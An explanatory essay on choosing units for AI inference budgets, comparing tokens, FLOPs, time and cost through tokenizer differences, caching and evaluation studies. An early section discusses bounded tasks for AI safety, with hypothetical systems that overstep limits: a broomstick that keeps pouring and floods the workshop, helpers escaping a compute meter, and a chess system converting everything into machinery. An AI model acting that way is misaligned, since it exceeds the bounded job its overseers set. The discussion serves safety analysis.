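# Choosing the unit of an inference budget: tokens, FLOPs, wall-clock time or dollars

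## How a language model spends computation on a task, and what a cap on it is for

An inference budget is a limit on how much computation an AI system may use on one task. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. The limit can be stated in tokens, FLOPs, elapsed time or money. A token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes in one step. A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, and FLOPs here means the number of these operations, not the number per second. Elapsed time and money both depend on things that have little to do with the computation itself.

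The choice of unit matters because a run can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, it can use few tokens but take many hours, or cost little money but require an enormous amount of arithmetic.

### What people want from a cap

The usual reason for a cap is to limit cost. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often write far more than the problem requires. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for shortening this output and gives needlessly long reasoning on simple questions as one of the main reasons for the work.

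People who test models set a cap for a different reason, which is to make scores comparable. Scores tend to rise as a model gets more computation. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern for a whole family of techniques. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows the budget. If one laboratory lets its model try each problem once and another takes the best of fifty attempts, the two percentages measure different things.

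The third reason is AI safety, since a cap might help keep a powerful system to a bounded job. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, contrasted two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A task-based system carries out short-term goals that its users give it, while a "Sovereign", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes its own long-range plans with no fixed end. Yudkowsky's example of the problem is to build a system that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, the same online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort.

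Limiting effort is the hard part of bounding a task. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the order covers one cauldron, expires at 1 p.m., and counts as fully met once the cauldron is 90% full. A broomstick that maximises its expected success will still flood the workshop. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory might be faulty, so it keeps adding buckets, each of which slightly raises the probability of success. The fix proposed on Arbital is a different decision rule, under which the broomstick accepts any plan that is at least 95% likely to fill the cauldron, carries it out, and does no more.

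A cap on computation addresses the same problem by ending the work at a set amount, whatever the system's decision rule. The protection is limited, because a system can do plenty of damage with few operations. Similarly, Arbital concedes that the repaired broomstick could still flood the workshop, since nothing in its new rule forbids excess. The cap would also have to cover every subprocess. In the cartoon, the broomstick makes helpers that go on pouring, and a meter on the original broomstick would not count their work.

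Drexler (2019) reached the idea of bounded resources through a different argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a job like translating a sentence, and argued that competition forces such systems to deliver results in limited time with limited resources. He had described services in almost the same words in an EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). A later LessWrong glossary entry, *AI Services*, summarizes the idea as "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

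The report also shows why giving a system a narrow subject does not limit how much effort it spends. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

Most of Drexler's argument, though, concerns resource use during development rather than during a task. He argues that if engineers penalise a system for using resources while they optimise it, it will not have abilities that its job does not need. The closest he comes to a per-task cap is his claim that restricting resources at a system's boundary constrains what the system can do. He reasons from engineering and economics, without experiments, and his argument does not guarantee that competition will keep budgets small, since a customer who profits from a thousand-hour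 run will pay for one.

None of these works settles on a unit. They use "effort" and "resources" to mean whatever the system uses up. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, a forum essay, argues for giving each task a finite budget and a test of completion, and it offers time as its example of the resource. Settling on a unit requires looking at what a language model uses up, and when.

### One request, step by step

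Hallie (2026), who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* how it processes a programmer's request. The software combines the programmer's message with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any files in use, and sends it all to a server. There a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and represents each one as an integer from a fixed vocabulary. In Hallie's illustration, "const" becomes 1978 and "await" becomes 4293.

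In the next phase, prefill, the model runs the input tokens through its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. All of the input is known in advance, so the hardware can process many tokens in parallel. In each layer, the model computes two sets of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it later uses to calculate how earlier text affects the next token. The server stores them in the key-value cache.

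Prefill ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Hallie's example, a good model gives "fetch" a high probability and "banana" almost none after the code fragment "const x = await". The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again to produce the next one, in a cycle called the decode loop. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the weights, and Hallie attributes most of the waiting time and output cost to this loop.

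Each prediction depends on the whole sequence, which Hallie describes the model as re-reading at every step. With the cache, however, only the newest token has to go through the layers, because the keys and values for earlier tokens are already stored. This takes much less arithmetic than reprocessing the whole sequence. The cache uses more memory with every token, and Feng and colleagues list memory among the serious problems of long reasoning.

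Prefilling a thousand input tokens takes roughly as much arithmetic as decoding a thousand output tokens. But the model can process the input tokens together, while the output tokens need a thousand passes, each of which has to wait for the one before.

Reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer, come from the same decode loop. Products often hide them from the user but bill for them. In Claude Code they cost the same per token as the visible answer, according to Hallie, and they stay in the input for the rest of the turn.

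A model requests an action by writing a tool call, a structured block of text that names a tool, such as one that reads a file, and gives its arguments. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles these calls. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the output to the model's input and queries the model again. The prompt for the next round also includes the model's reasoning and tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. OpenAI notes that one turn of conversation can contain many rounds, and that the prompt for the next turn includes the earlier messages and tool calls.

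Each input repeats nearly all of the one before, so the total grows quickly. InfoQ quotes a description of the data sent over a conversation as "quadratic". For example, suppose the first input has 10,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. Over twenty rounds, the model writes 10,000 tokens and the last input is 48,000 tokens long, but the twenty inputs total 580,000 tokens. Over forty rounds, the inputs total 1.96 million tokens, more than three times as many for twice the rounds.

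Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work by keeping the key-value cache from one round to the next. If it works perfectly in the twenty-round run, the server processes each of those 48,000 tokens only about once. A "50,000-token budget" is therefore ambiguous even with a fixed tokenizer. The run is well within the budget if we count the tokens written and just within it if we count the longest input, but the tokens sent total more than ten times the budget.

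### Where each unit is read off

All four units describe this one path, but they take their readings at different points on it.

| Unit | Where the reading comes from | What can change it for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The tokenizer for input, the decode loop for output | How the tokenizer cuts text; whether repeated input counts |
| FLOPs | The chips, on every pass through the weights | Model size, length of the input, reuse of the cache |
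| Elapsed time | A clock, from the request to the final message | Hardware, queues, slow tools |
| Money | The provider's bill | Price lists, discounts for cached input, charges for tools |

Feng and colleagues likewise list FLOPs, latency (the time from input to response) and token count as separate measures of efficiency. They count only output tokens, so their token count for the invented run would be 10,000. A customer can usually see tokens, time and money, but can at best estimate the arithmetic, because it happens on the provider's machines.

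### What stops the run

A limit in one of these units can be a hard cap or an advisory budget. Software or hardware outside the model enforces a hard cap and ends the run when the count reaches it. With an advisory budget, the system gives the model the limit and relies on the model to stay within it.

Claude Code has both a hard cap and settings that only guide the model. The only hard cap, according to Hallie, is max_tokens, which cuts off a response partway through when it reaches the limit. The effort setting is guidance that the model receives as input and has been trained to follow by being more or less thorough. In Hallie's illustration, high effort produces about seven times as many tokens as low effort on the same prompt. Task budgets are also guidance, and Anthropic trains the model to wrap up as it nears the budget.

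A hard cap guarantees that usage stays within the limit, but it may cut an answer off partway. An advisory budget gives the model a chance to finish properly, but how reliably the model keeps to it has to be measured. A limit of 1,000 tokens per response still permits 20,000 over twenty rounds, so a hard cap on the whole task needs software around the agent loop that adds up usage and refuses the next call once the budget is spent.

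### Two tests for a unit

A budget is comparable across systems if the same number allows about the same amount of computation in each. If a teacher sets a ten-page limit on an essay but no type size, some students can stay within the limit and still hand in twice as many words as others. Similarly, if a small model and a very large one each get 10,000 tokens, the large one can use much more computation.

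Substitution means moving work from the quantity a cap counts to one it doesn't. If the teacher switches to a word limit that excludes footnotes, students shorten the main text and move their argument into the notes. Similarly, a ten-minute limit on a language model doesn't restrict how many attempts run at once. Zhang and colleagues distinguish sequential methods, in which later steps build on earlier ones, from parallel methods, which generate several answers and combine them. With enough hardware, generating fifty answers in parallel can take about as long as generating one, while using fifty times the output tokens.

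People use "comparable" to mean equal computation, equal cost or equal capability. As a test of a unit, comparability means equal computation. A token count alone is rarely enough to establish even that. Feng and colleagues describe a metric, accuracy per computation unit, that divides a model's accuracy by the product of its parameter count and its token count. By this measure, a model with ten times the parameters uses ten times as much computation to write the same number of tokens.

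Two runs that cost the same may use different amounts of computation, because cost also depends on price. A provider can halve its prices without changing the operations a model performs, and two companies can charge different amounts for the same work. A model that costs more per token can also cost less per task. Hallie says that on hard tasks a large model can reach a given quality in fewer steps than a smaller one, which makes the whole job cheaper. She illustrates this with curves that don't show benchmark data, but the mechanism is plausible.

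Capability is the hardest thing to equalize by capping resources. Hallie reports that in Anthropic's testing its largest model, Fable, finished jobs that the smaller Opus and Sonnet could not finish at any effort setting. Anthropic was testing its own products, but if the result is right, no exchange rate between Fable's tokens and Sonnet's would make the two models equal on those jobs. This is acceptable to an evaluator, who fixes the computation or the cost to see how capability differs. It is a bigger problem for someone who sets a cap for safety, because they worry about what the system can do before it stops, and a better model can do more under the same cap.

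## The case for counting tokens, and the problem of different tokenizers

Tokens are usually the first unit people think of for a cap, largely because providers bill by the token and so already count every one. The bill includes hidden reasoning, which Anthropic charges for as output. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's open-source tokenizer, gives two reasons to count tokens, which are to work out the price and to check whether a text is too long for the model. To cap a run by tokens, a tester needs only a running total and a rule for stopping.

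A token cap can be enforced exactly. The max_tokens setting limits the length of a single response, but software can also use it to enforce a cap on a whole task. Suppose the cap is 5 million tokens, the run has used 4.9 million, and the next input is 90,000 tokens long. The software sets max_tokens to 10,000 for that call, so the run can't go over the cap.

A token count also doesn't depend on how busy the hardware is. If a server slows to half its speed, a run with a time limit gets about half as much done, while a run with a token limit does the same work but takes twice as long.

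Token counts also roughly track how much work a task takes. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the time a skilled human would take on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed to solve it. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

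AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are looser than the fitted trend. Even at an exponent of 1.0, a model that needs 3 million tokens for an hour's work would need about 120 million for a forty-hour week, rather than billions. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has checked it only in software and cybersecurity.

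### The AI Security Institute's budget sweep

The most thorough use of tokens as a budget so far also comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined to what extent low scores on hard tests mean only that the model ran out of budget. For their main suite, they ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks, and they added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

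The cap applied to each run separately and counted all of the tested model's input, output and reasoning tokens. It left out the tokens of a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which graded answers on two of the benchmarks and checked whether a run had started to repeat itself. Excluding them is sensible because the grader's work is part of the test rather than the attempt.

Caps in the main suite ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens. The cybersecurity caps were higher, at 50 million per capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden string, and up to 100 million for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. No model in the study could fit that many tokens in its context, so whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary the model wrote and continued the run.

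To see what these caps added, the researchers needed to know what budgets other testers had used, but those testers had stated their limits in different units: minutes, turns (single calls to the model) or output tokens.

| Benchmark | Limit in published tests | Same limit as the study states it, in total tokens | Cap in the study | Average gain from the higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
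| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 50 to 250 turns | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million total tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 16,000 to 64,000 output tokens | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 output tokens | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

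For the limits in minutes and turns, McFadyen and colleagues went back to their own runs and noted how many tokens the model had used in each when the published limit would have stopped it. They averaged these totals for each model and took the median across models.

In these results, turns and minutes convert poorly into tokens. Five times as many turns corresponded to about 34 times as many tokens, as one would expect when each turn resends the whole conversation. About twenty times as many minutes corresponded to only eight times as many tokens, probably in part because many runs finish early. The figure for minutes also depends on how fast the servers were when AISI ran the tests. The researchers use the converted values only to mark where typical budgets lie, and the values aren't reliable enough for much else.

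The gains from extra tokens vary widely between benchmarks. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a model stopped at the usual budget scores about twelve points lower than it could have. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only twelve problems, with a margin of error of plus or minus 11 points. On HealthBench, the extra tokens barely improved scores, although the study's cap was more than 600 times the usual one.

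These gains also depend on the starting point. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows a gain of around one point on the same benchmarks because it starts from the top of the published range, after most of the improvement has happened.

In cybersecurity, estimates of what current models can do depend on the size of the token cap. AISI estimates a time horizon, the length of task (in human time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier experiment with the security company Irregular, in which models solved about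 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Readers often can't tell where a tester stopped. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit. Limits on time and cost were reported even less often, with 47 sources giving no time limit and 57 giving no cost limit.

### Which tokens a cap counts

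A limit of "a million tokens" can mean at least three things. Some limits cover only output, like the 8,192 output tokens in the original paper on Humanity's Last Exam. A limit on total tokens also includes the input, which is counted again at every call. A third kind of limit would count each piece of input once, when it first enters the conversation. The twenty-round run from the previous section uses 10,000 tokens by the first count, about 590,000 by the second and about 48,000 by the third.

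An output-only limit suits a test in which the model reads a short question and writes an answer. It works badly for agents, because an agent that reads an entire code base and then changes one line uses almost none of its allowance. A limit on total tokens includes the reading, but it penalizes runs that make many small calls, because each call repeats the conversation so far. Counting only the new input in each call removes the repetition, but how closely the count then matches the actual computation depends on the server's cache.

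It's easy to confuse output tokens with total tokens. The published limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are in output tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues list the same numbers as total tokens when they calculate the gains from larger budgets. Total tokens include input, so a run reaches 64,000 total tokens before it has written 64,000. This makes the score at the "usual" budget slightly too low and the gain from a larger budget slightly too high. The error is small for one answer to a short question, but it grows when a model submits many answers in a row, as it could in this study, because the earlier attempts go back into the input. The study counts only output tokens in its analysis of whether newer models solve tasks more efficiently.

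Token counts also include tokens that nobody typed. OpenAI adds about three tokens of formatting to each message, and more for each tool the model may call. The company warns that the counting method can change from model to model. In its example, six short messages come to 129 tokens for GPT-4 and 124 for GPT-4o.

A cap therefore has to state which tokens count, for example "5 million tokens per task, counting all input at every call, all output and all reasoning, for every call to the tested model, but not for the grader." Two testers using that definition would stop the same run at the same place. The same cap may still allow two models different amounts of work, because each model's tokens come from its own tokenizer.

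### Why the same text has different counts

A tokenizer is built from statistics about text. UNC Charlotte's *BPE Tokenization using tiktoken*, a short programming notebook, describes the common method, byte-pair encoding (BPE). The procedure starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of documents, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new piece, and counts again. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early, and "th" and "e" soon after, so that "the" becomes a single token. The procedure stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. The list of merges is then fixed, and the tokenizer applies it to any new text.

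Strings that are common in the documents the developer used to train the tokenizer get long tokens, and rare strings break into fragments. Vocabulary sizes also differ a lot. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers across 100 human languages and 20 programming languages, lists 50,257 entries for GPT-2 in 2019 and 100,263 for GPT-4 in 2023. Among models from 2025, Qwen3 has 151,669 and Gemma 3 has 262,145.

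A bigger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, but not for every text. OpenAI's guide runs the same strings through several generations of the company's tokenizers:

| Text | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| "antidisestablishmentarianism" | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| "2 + 2 = 4" | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| A birthday greeting in Japanese (nine characters) | 14 | 9 | 8 |

The Japanese greeting's token count fell by almost half. GPT-3's tokenizer had so few tokens for Japanese that it split five of the nine characters into two tokens each. The sum takes more tokens than before because the newer tokenizers give some of the spaces before digits their own token. Indentation in code causes a similar problem, because a tokenizer can treat a run of spaces as one token or as many. OpenAI notes that two of its older encodings, one of them for its code-writing models, usually give the same tokens except on code.

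The largest differences are between languages. The classic account is *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa, Torr and Bibi, 2023). According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), it found that the number of tokens for equivalent content varied by a factor of 2 to 15 between languages. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect on customers' bills, extending an earlier comparison of English and Japanese to 21 more languages. Both 2023 papers predate the recent larger vocabularies, and OpenAI's figures for Japanese suggest that some of the gap has since closed.

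Token counts for the same text can also differ between one company's models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it announced a new tokenizer that turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. The price per token stayed the same. Two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, use the same tokenizer, and Anthropic's documentation for them gives the increase as roughly 30% over models from before Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville compared real usage before and after the switch and found that costs rose by 12% to 27% for all but short prompts. Those increases also reflect any change in how much the new model writes.

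### One passage under two tokenizers

Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the same texts through Anthropic's old and new tokenizers. The system prompt for Opus 4.7, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model, came to 5,039 tokens with the old tokenizer and 7,335 with the new one. That is 1.46 times as many, which is outside the range Anthropic had announced.

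If both models have a cap of 100,000 tokens and work with text like this, Opus 4.6 can process 19.8 copies of the passage and Opus 4.7 can process 13.6, which is 31% less text. Opus 4.7 would need a cap of about 146,000 tokens to process as much text as Opus 4.6.

The ratio depends heavily on the material. Willison also tried a thirty-page PDF, which came to 56,482 tokens under the old tokenizer and 60,934 under the new one, a ratio of 1.08. For similar pages, 100,000 tokens would cover about 53 with the older model and 49 with the newer. The count tripled for a large screenshot, but Willison traced this to the newer model's ability to process images at a higher resolution. A small image used almost the same number of tokens in both.

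### What the mismatch does to a cap

Whether the cap treats Opus 4.7 unfairly depends on what the cap is for. A model goes through its layers once for each token it writes, however much text the token holds. If two models are the same size and differ only in their tokenizers, each makes 100,000 passes to write 100,000 output tokens, so they do about the same computation even though one produces less text.

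Token budgets are comparable when they allow equal computation, so differences between tokenizers are a smaller problem than the example suggests, and differences in model size are a bigger problem than differences between tokenizers. The tokenizer matters more to someone who thinks of a token budget as a quantity of work, like a word limit.

AISI's results give a rough idea of how much tokenizers affect scores. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets, and they gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the same token caps. The four limitations they list don't include differences between tokenizers. This omission probably matters little for comparisons between Claude models in the main suite, which stops at Opus 4.6. As far as Willison could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. But the cybersecurity results include both Claude Mythos Preview,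 which has the new tokenizer, and Opus 4.6, which has the old one. At 30% more tokens for the same text, Mythos Preview's 50 million tokens held about as much text as 38 million of Opus 4.6's.

This does little to undermine AISI's findings. A twentyfold increase in the cap, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made the time horizon about seven times as long. If the horizon grows smoothly between those points, 30% more tokens would lengthen it by a little under 20%. Any correction would also favour Mythos Preview, the newer model, which would strengthen AISI's conclusion that newer models gain more from large budgets.

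The mismatch between tokenizers may not matter at all when the token cap is generous, because few runs reach it. On four of the five main benchmarks, the cap ended fewer than 8% of the runs. Most of the other runs stopped because the model had found the right answer or had begun to repeat itself. On the fifth, TerminalBench, the cap ended about a third of the runs in which the model got no feedback.

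A ratio of 15 between languages is much more serious, because a cap of 100,000 tokens would then hold only as much content as about 6,700 tokens in the language the tokenizer encodes most efficiently. A model can reduce the effect by reasoning in English and translating only the answer, but it still has to read the task's documents in their original language.

### Counting everyone's text the same way

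One remedy is to run every model's text through a single public tokenizer, such as one from OpenAI's free tiktoken library. Two models that wrote the same passage would then get the same count, even if their own tokenizers split it differently.

Recounting requires the text, and much of it may be hidden reasoning. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought, only a readable summary to customers who ask for one. An outside tester can see how many thinking tokens were billed but can't recount them with a different tokenizer. The provider could do the recount, but the tester would have to trust the result. Any reference tokenizer also favours some languages over others. The Japanese greeting would be 14 tokens with GPT-3's tokenizer and 8 with GPT-4o's.

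Anyone can count characters or bytes without choosing a vocabulary, but these units aren't neutral between languages either. The Japanese greeting has 9 characters and "Happy birthday" has 14, so a limit on characters favours Japanese. In the usual encoding, each of those Japanese characters takes three bytes and each English letter takes one, so the greetings are 27 and 14 bytes long, and a limit on bytes favours English. Every space of indentation in code also counts towards a character limit.

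*The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* notes that models that work directly on characters or bytes, such as CANINE and ByT5, remove the disparity between tokenizers but produce longer sequences. Such a model would reach an ordinary token cap several times sooner than one with a large vocabulary. A cap in characters would let both write the same amount, but the character or byte model would make several times as many passes to do so. The two Claude models show the same effect on a smaller scale. If both may write the same number of characters, Opus 4.7 can make up to 46% more passes on text like the system prompt. Measuring text in a common unit therefore makes the amount of writing equal but the amount of computation less equal, so it is the wrong choice for a cap on computation.

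The remaining option is to keep each model's own tokens and adjust the cap by a conversion factor. A tester could give models with Anthropic's new tokenizer 130,000 tokens wherever the older ones get 100,000. This needs no access to hidden text, and a tester can measure the factor with the provider's counting tool, as Willison did. But the factor is approximate because the true ratio varies with the material. On material like Willison's PDF, where the ratio is 1.08, a factor of 1.3 gives the newer model about 20% too many tokens. On the system prompt, it gives about 11% too few. Using the factor is therefore more accurate than making no adjustment for the system prompt, but less accurate for the PDF.

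The factor would be more accurate if testers measured it on the kind of text the task involves. But they can measure it only on text they can see, and hidden reasoning may well have a different ratio. Someone would also have to update the factors, since a new model can bring a new tokenizer. For a comparison between successive models from one company, this takes little work and is probably worth doing. A rule that covers every developer and every language would need a large table of ratios, many of them disputed.

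### Whether a developer could enlarge its tokens

A developer whose model faces a tight token cap can loosen it somewhat by making each token hold more text. Vocabularies have grown about fivefold since GPT-2. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* cites work from 2021 in which dividing the vocabulary differently cut the tokens per word by 15% to 30% for languages that tokenizers had handled poorly. A developer can also let tokens run across the spaces between words, so that a common phrase becomes a single token. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), which presents a prototype tokenizer optimized for French, lists work on such "cross-boundary" tokenization among its references.

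Each addition to the vocabulary saves fewer tokens than the last, because the most common strings are already single tokens and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. OpenAI roughly doubled its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the Japanese greeting only went from 9 tokens to 8, and the other two examples got no shorter. It is also harder for a model to learn what a token means when that token rarely appears in its training data. And because a model learns to read and write with a particular tokenizer, a developer can't simply swap in a new one before a test. The developer would have to plan the change before training the model, or adapt the model afterwards.

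Anthropic's new tokenizer, the one recent change with good measurements, went the other way and produces more tokens from the same text. The company presents this as a tradeoff for better text processing. If the price per token stays the same, smaller tokens also bring in more money for the same text. A developer could still switch to larger tokens if a token cap began to drive away customers or lower its test scores, but there is no sign that any developer has done so to get around a cap.

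Larger tokens would do little to loosen a cap meant to limit computation, because the model would still make one pass for each token, with slightly more arithmetic at the end of each pass to choose from a longer list of possible tokens. But a cap meant to limit how much a system can read and write would become looser, even if the number stayed the same. Testers can at least detect this easily in text they supply, by keeping a few fixed passages in different languages, with some code among them, and counting their tokens on every new model before setting the cap.

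## The case for counting operations, and how serving methods change the count

Two models can write the same number of tokens while one does more than twenty times as much arithmetic as the other. FLOPs count the multiplications and additions directly, so they come closer than any other unit to what an inference budget is meant to limit. Lalan, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search*, report their software-testing system's compute in FLOPs because the number doesn't depend on the hardware. DatologyAI (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, measures its models in FLOPs per correct answer because token counts aren't comparable between models.

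Governments already count operations when they regulate training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10^26 operations. These are thresholds for legal duties, not caps, but a regulator who counts training in operations could limit inference in the same unit.

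### Two operations per parameter

Developers rarely measure operations directly. They estimate them, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTTS*, derive the usual estimate. To process a token, the chip multiplies each of the model's weights, or parameters, by a number that depends on the token, and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters does about 2N operations per token. A model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. (For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, N has to be smaller.)

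Attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, adds to this count. In every layer, the model compares a vector for the new token with the stored key of each earlier token, then takes a weighted sum of the stored values. If each vector has D numbers, the comparison and the sum each take about 2D operations per earlier token. With L layers and t earlier tokens, attention takes 4LDt operations, which brings the total to 2N + 4LDt per token.

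The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the length of the context. How soon attention matters depends on the model's shape. Meta's Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters have 28 layers of width 3,072 and 80 layers of width 8,192. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following context lengths:

| Model | Attention adds 1% | Attention adds 10% | Attention doubles the total |
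|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 170 tokens | 1,700 tokens | 17,000 tokens |
| Llama 70B | 530 tokens | 5,300 tokens | 53,000 tokens |

Wang and colleagues drop the attention term from their conversions because it is typically less than 1% of the total. This is about right for their question-answering prompts, which average 256 tokens or fewer. For a 70B model processing their longest prompts (2,048 tokens), the formula puts attention at about 2%. DatologyAI also leaves attention out, but concedes that it is a "non-trivial share" of the work for a 4B model that writes about 1,300 tokens per answer.

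For agents, attention takes too many operations to ignore. In AISI's tests, the context could reach 130,000 tokens. At that length, Llama 70B would do about 2.4 times as many operations in attention as in the rest of the model. Many newer models do fewer attention operations because some of their layers attend only to nearby tokens, so a tester can't assume Llama's figures apply to another model.

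### Matching a small model against a large one

Researchers can use the formula to work out how many tokens one model can generate with the same computation as another. Those who study test-time scaling, which means giving a trained model more computation per question, often ask whether a small model with many attempts can beat a large model with one. Giving both models the same number of tokens or attempts would make this comparison unfair to the small model.

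Wang and colleagues compare the operations that a large and a small model need for a question of 128 tokens and an answer of 64. A 70B model processes all 192 tokens in about 26.9 trillion operations. A 3B model needs 0.77 trillion to process the question and 0.38 trillion to generate each answer. The 3B model can therefore process the question once and generate 68 answers with the operations that the 70B model uses for one.

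The figure of 68 answers holds only if the small model reads the question once and reuses that work for every answer. If it had to read the question again each time, it could write only 23 answers, because the large model has about 23 times as many parameters. This assumption about how the server handles repeated text changes the exchange rate almost threefold.

At equal FLOPs, the better model size depended on the task. Smaller Llama models did better at answering questions from text that another model had already retrieved, on budgets below about 100 trillion operations. Larger models did better at finding the relevant text, where extra attempts barely helped the small ones. Wang and colleagues don't report the variance of their results, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

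In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared a small model that had extra inference with a model about 14 times larger, giving both the same total number of operations for training and inference. Training takes about 6N operations per token, three times as many as inference, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight.

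The small model saves so much on training that its inference allowance can become very large. If M is the size ratio, the small model can generate M + 3(M − 1)/R times as many tokens as the large one, where R is the number of tokens the large model generates over its use divided by the number of training tokens. Snell and colleagues tried three values of R. With M = 14, they work out as follows:

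| R | Tokens the small model can generate, relative to the large model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

Extra inference worked better on easy and medium mathematics questions, or when R was low, while the larger model usually worked better on hard questions, or when R was high. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute aren't interchangeable one for one, which is a problem for any rule that simply adds them.

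A per-task cap excludes training compute, so it allows the small model only 14 times as many tokens as the large one. This is close to the case of R = 22, the one least favourable to small models. The same caution applies to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which reports that small models can beat much larger ones on mathematics with 100 to 1,000 times fewer total FLOPs, because that total also includes training. The paper also reports that the small models needed fewer inference FLOPs, which is the result relevant to a per-task cap.

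### What caching does to the count

These comparisons all take the number of tokens the model processes as given. For an agent, that number depends heavily on the cache. If an agent works for 100 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the inputs total 5.05 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A server with a perfect cache therefore processes about a fiftieth as many tokens as a server without one.

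The gap in operations is slightly smaller, because even with a cache the model has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. For Llama 70B, the totals are:

| | Without a cache | With a perfect cache |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 5.05 million | 100,000 |
| Operations, without attention | 707 quadrillion | 14 quadrillion |
| Operations, with attention | 1,150 quadrillion | 27 quadrillion |

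With attention included, the run without a cache takes about 42 times as many operations, even though the model reads and writes the same text in both runs and ends with the same answer. Under a cap on operations that just covered the 100 turns with a cache, the run without a cache would have to stop after turn 18.

Caches can also be lost partway through a run. A server may delete a conversation's cache to make room for another, or pass the next request to a machine that doesn't have it. If this happens just before turn 100, the previous 99,000 tokens must be processed again, which nearly doubles the total processed over the run. A hard cap on operations could therefore end one run and let an identical one finish, only because the server was busier during the first.

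### Why decoding waits for memory

Operations are a less attractive unit because they often don't predict how long decoding takes or what it costs. The chip spends most of its decoding time fetching weights from memory. To generate one token for one user, it has to fetch every weight, and it uses each one for only two operations.

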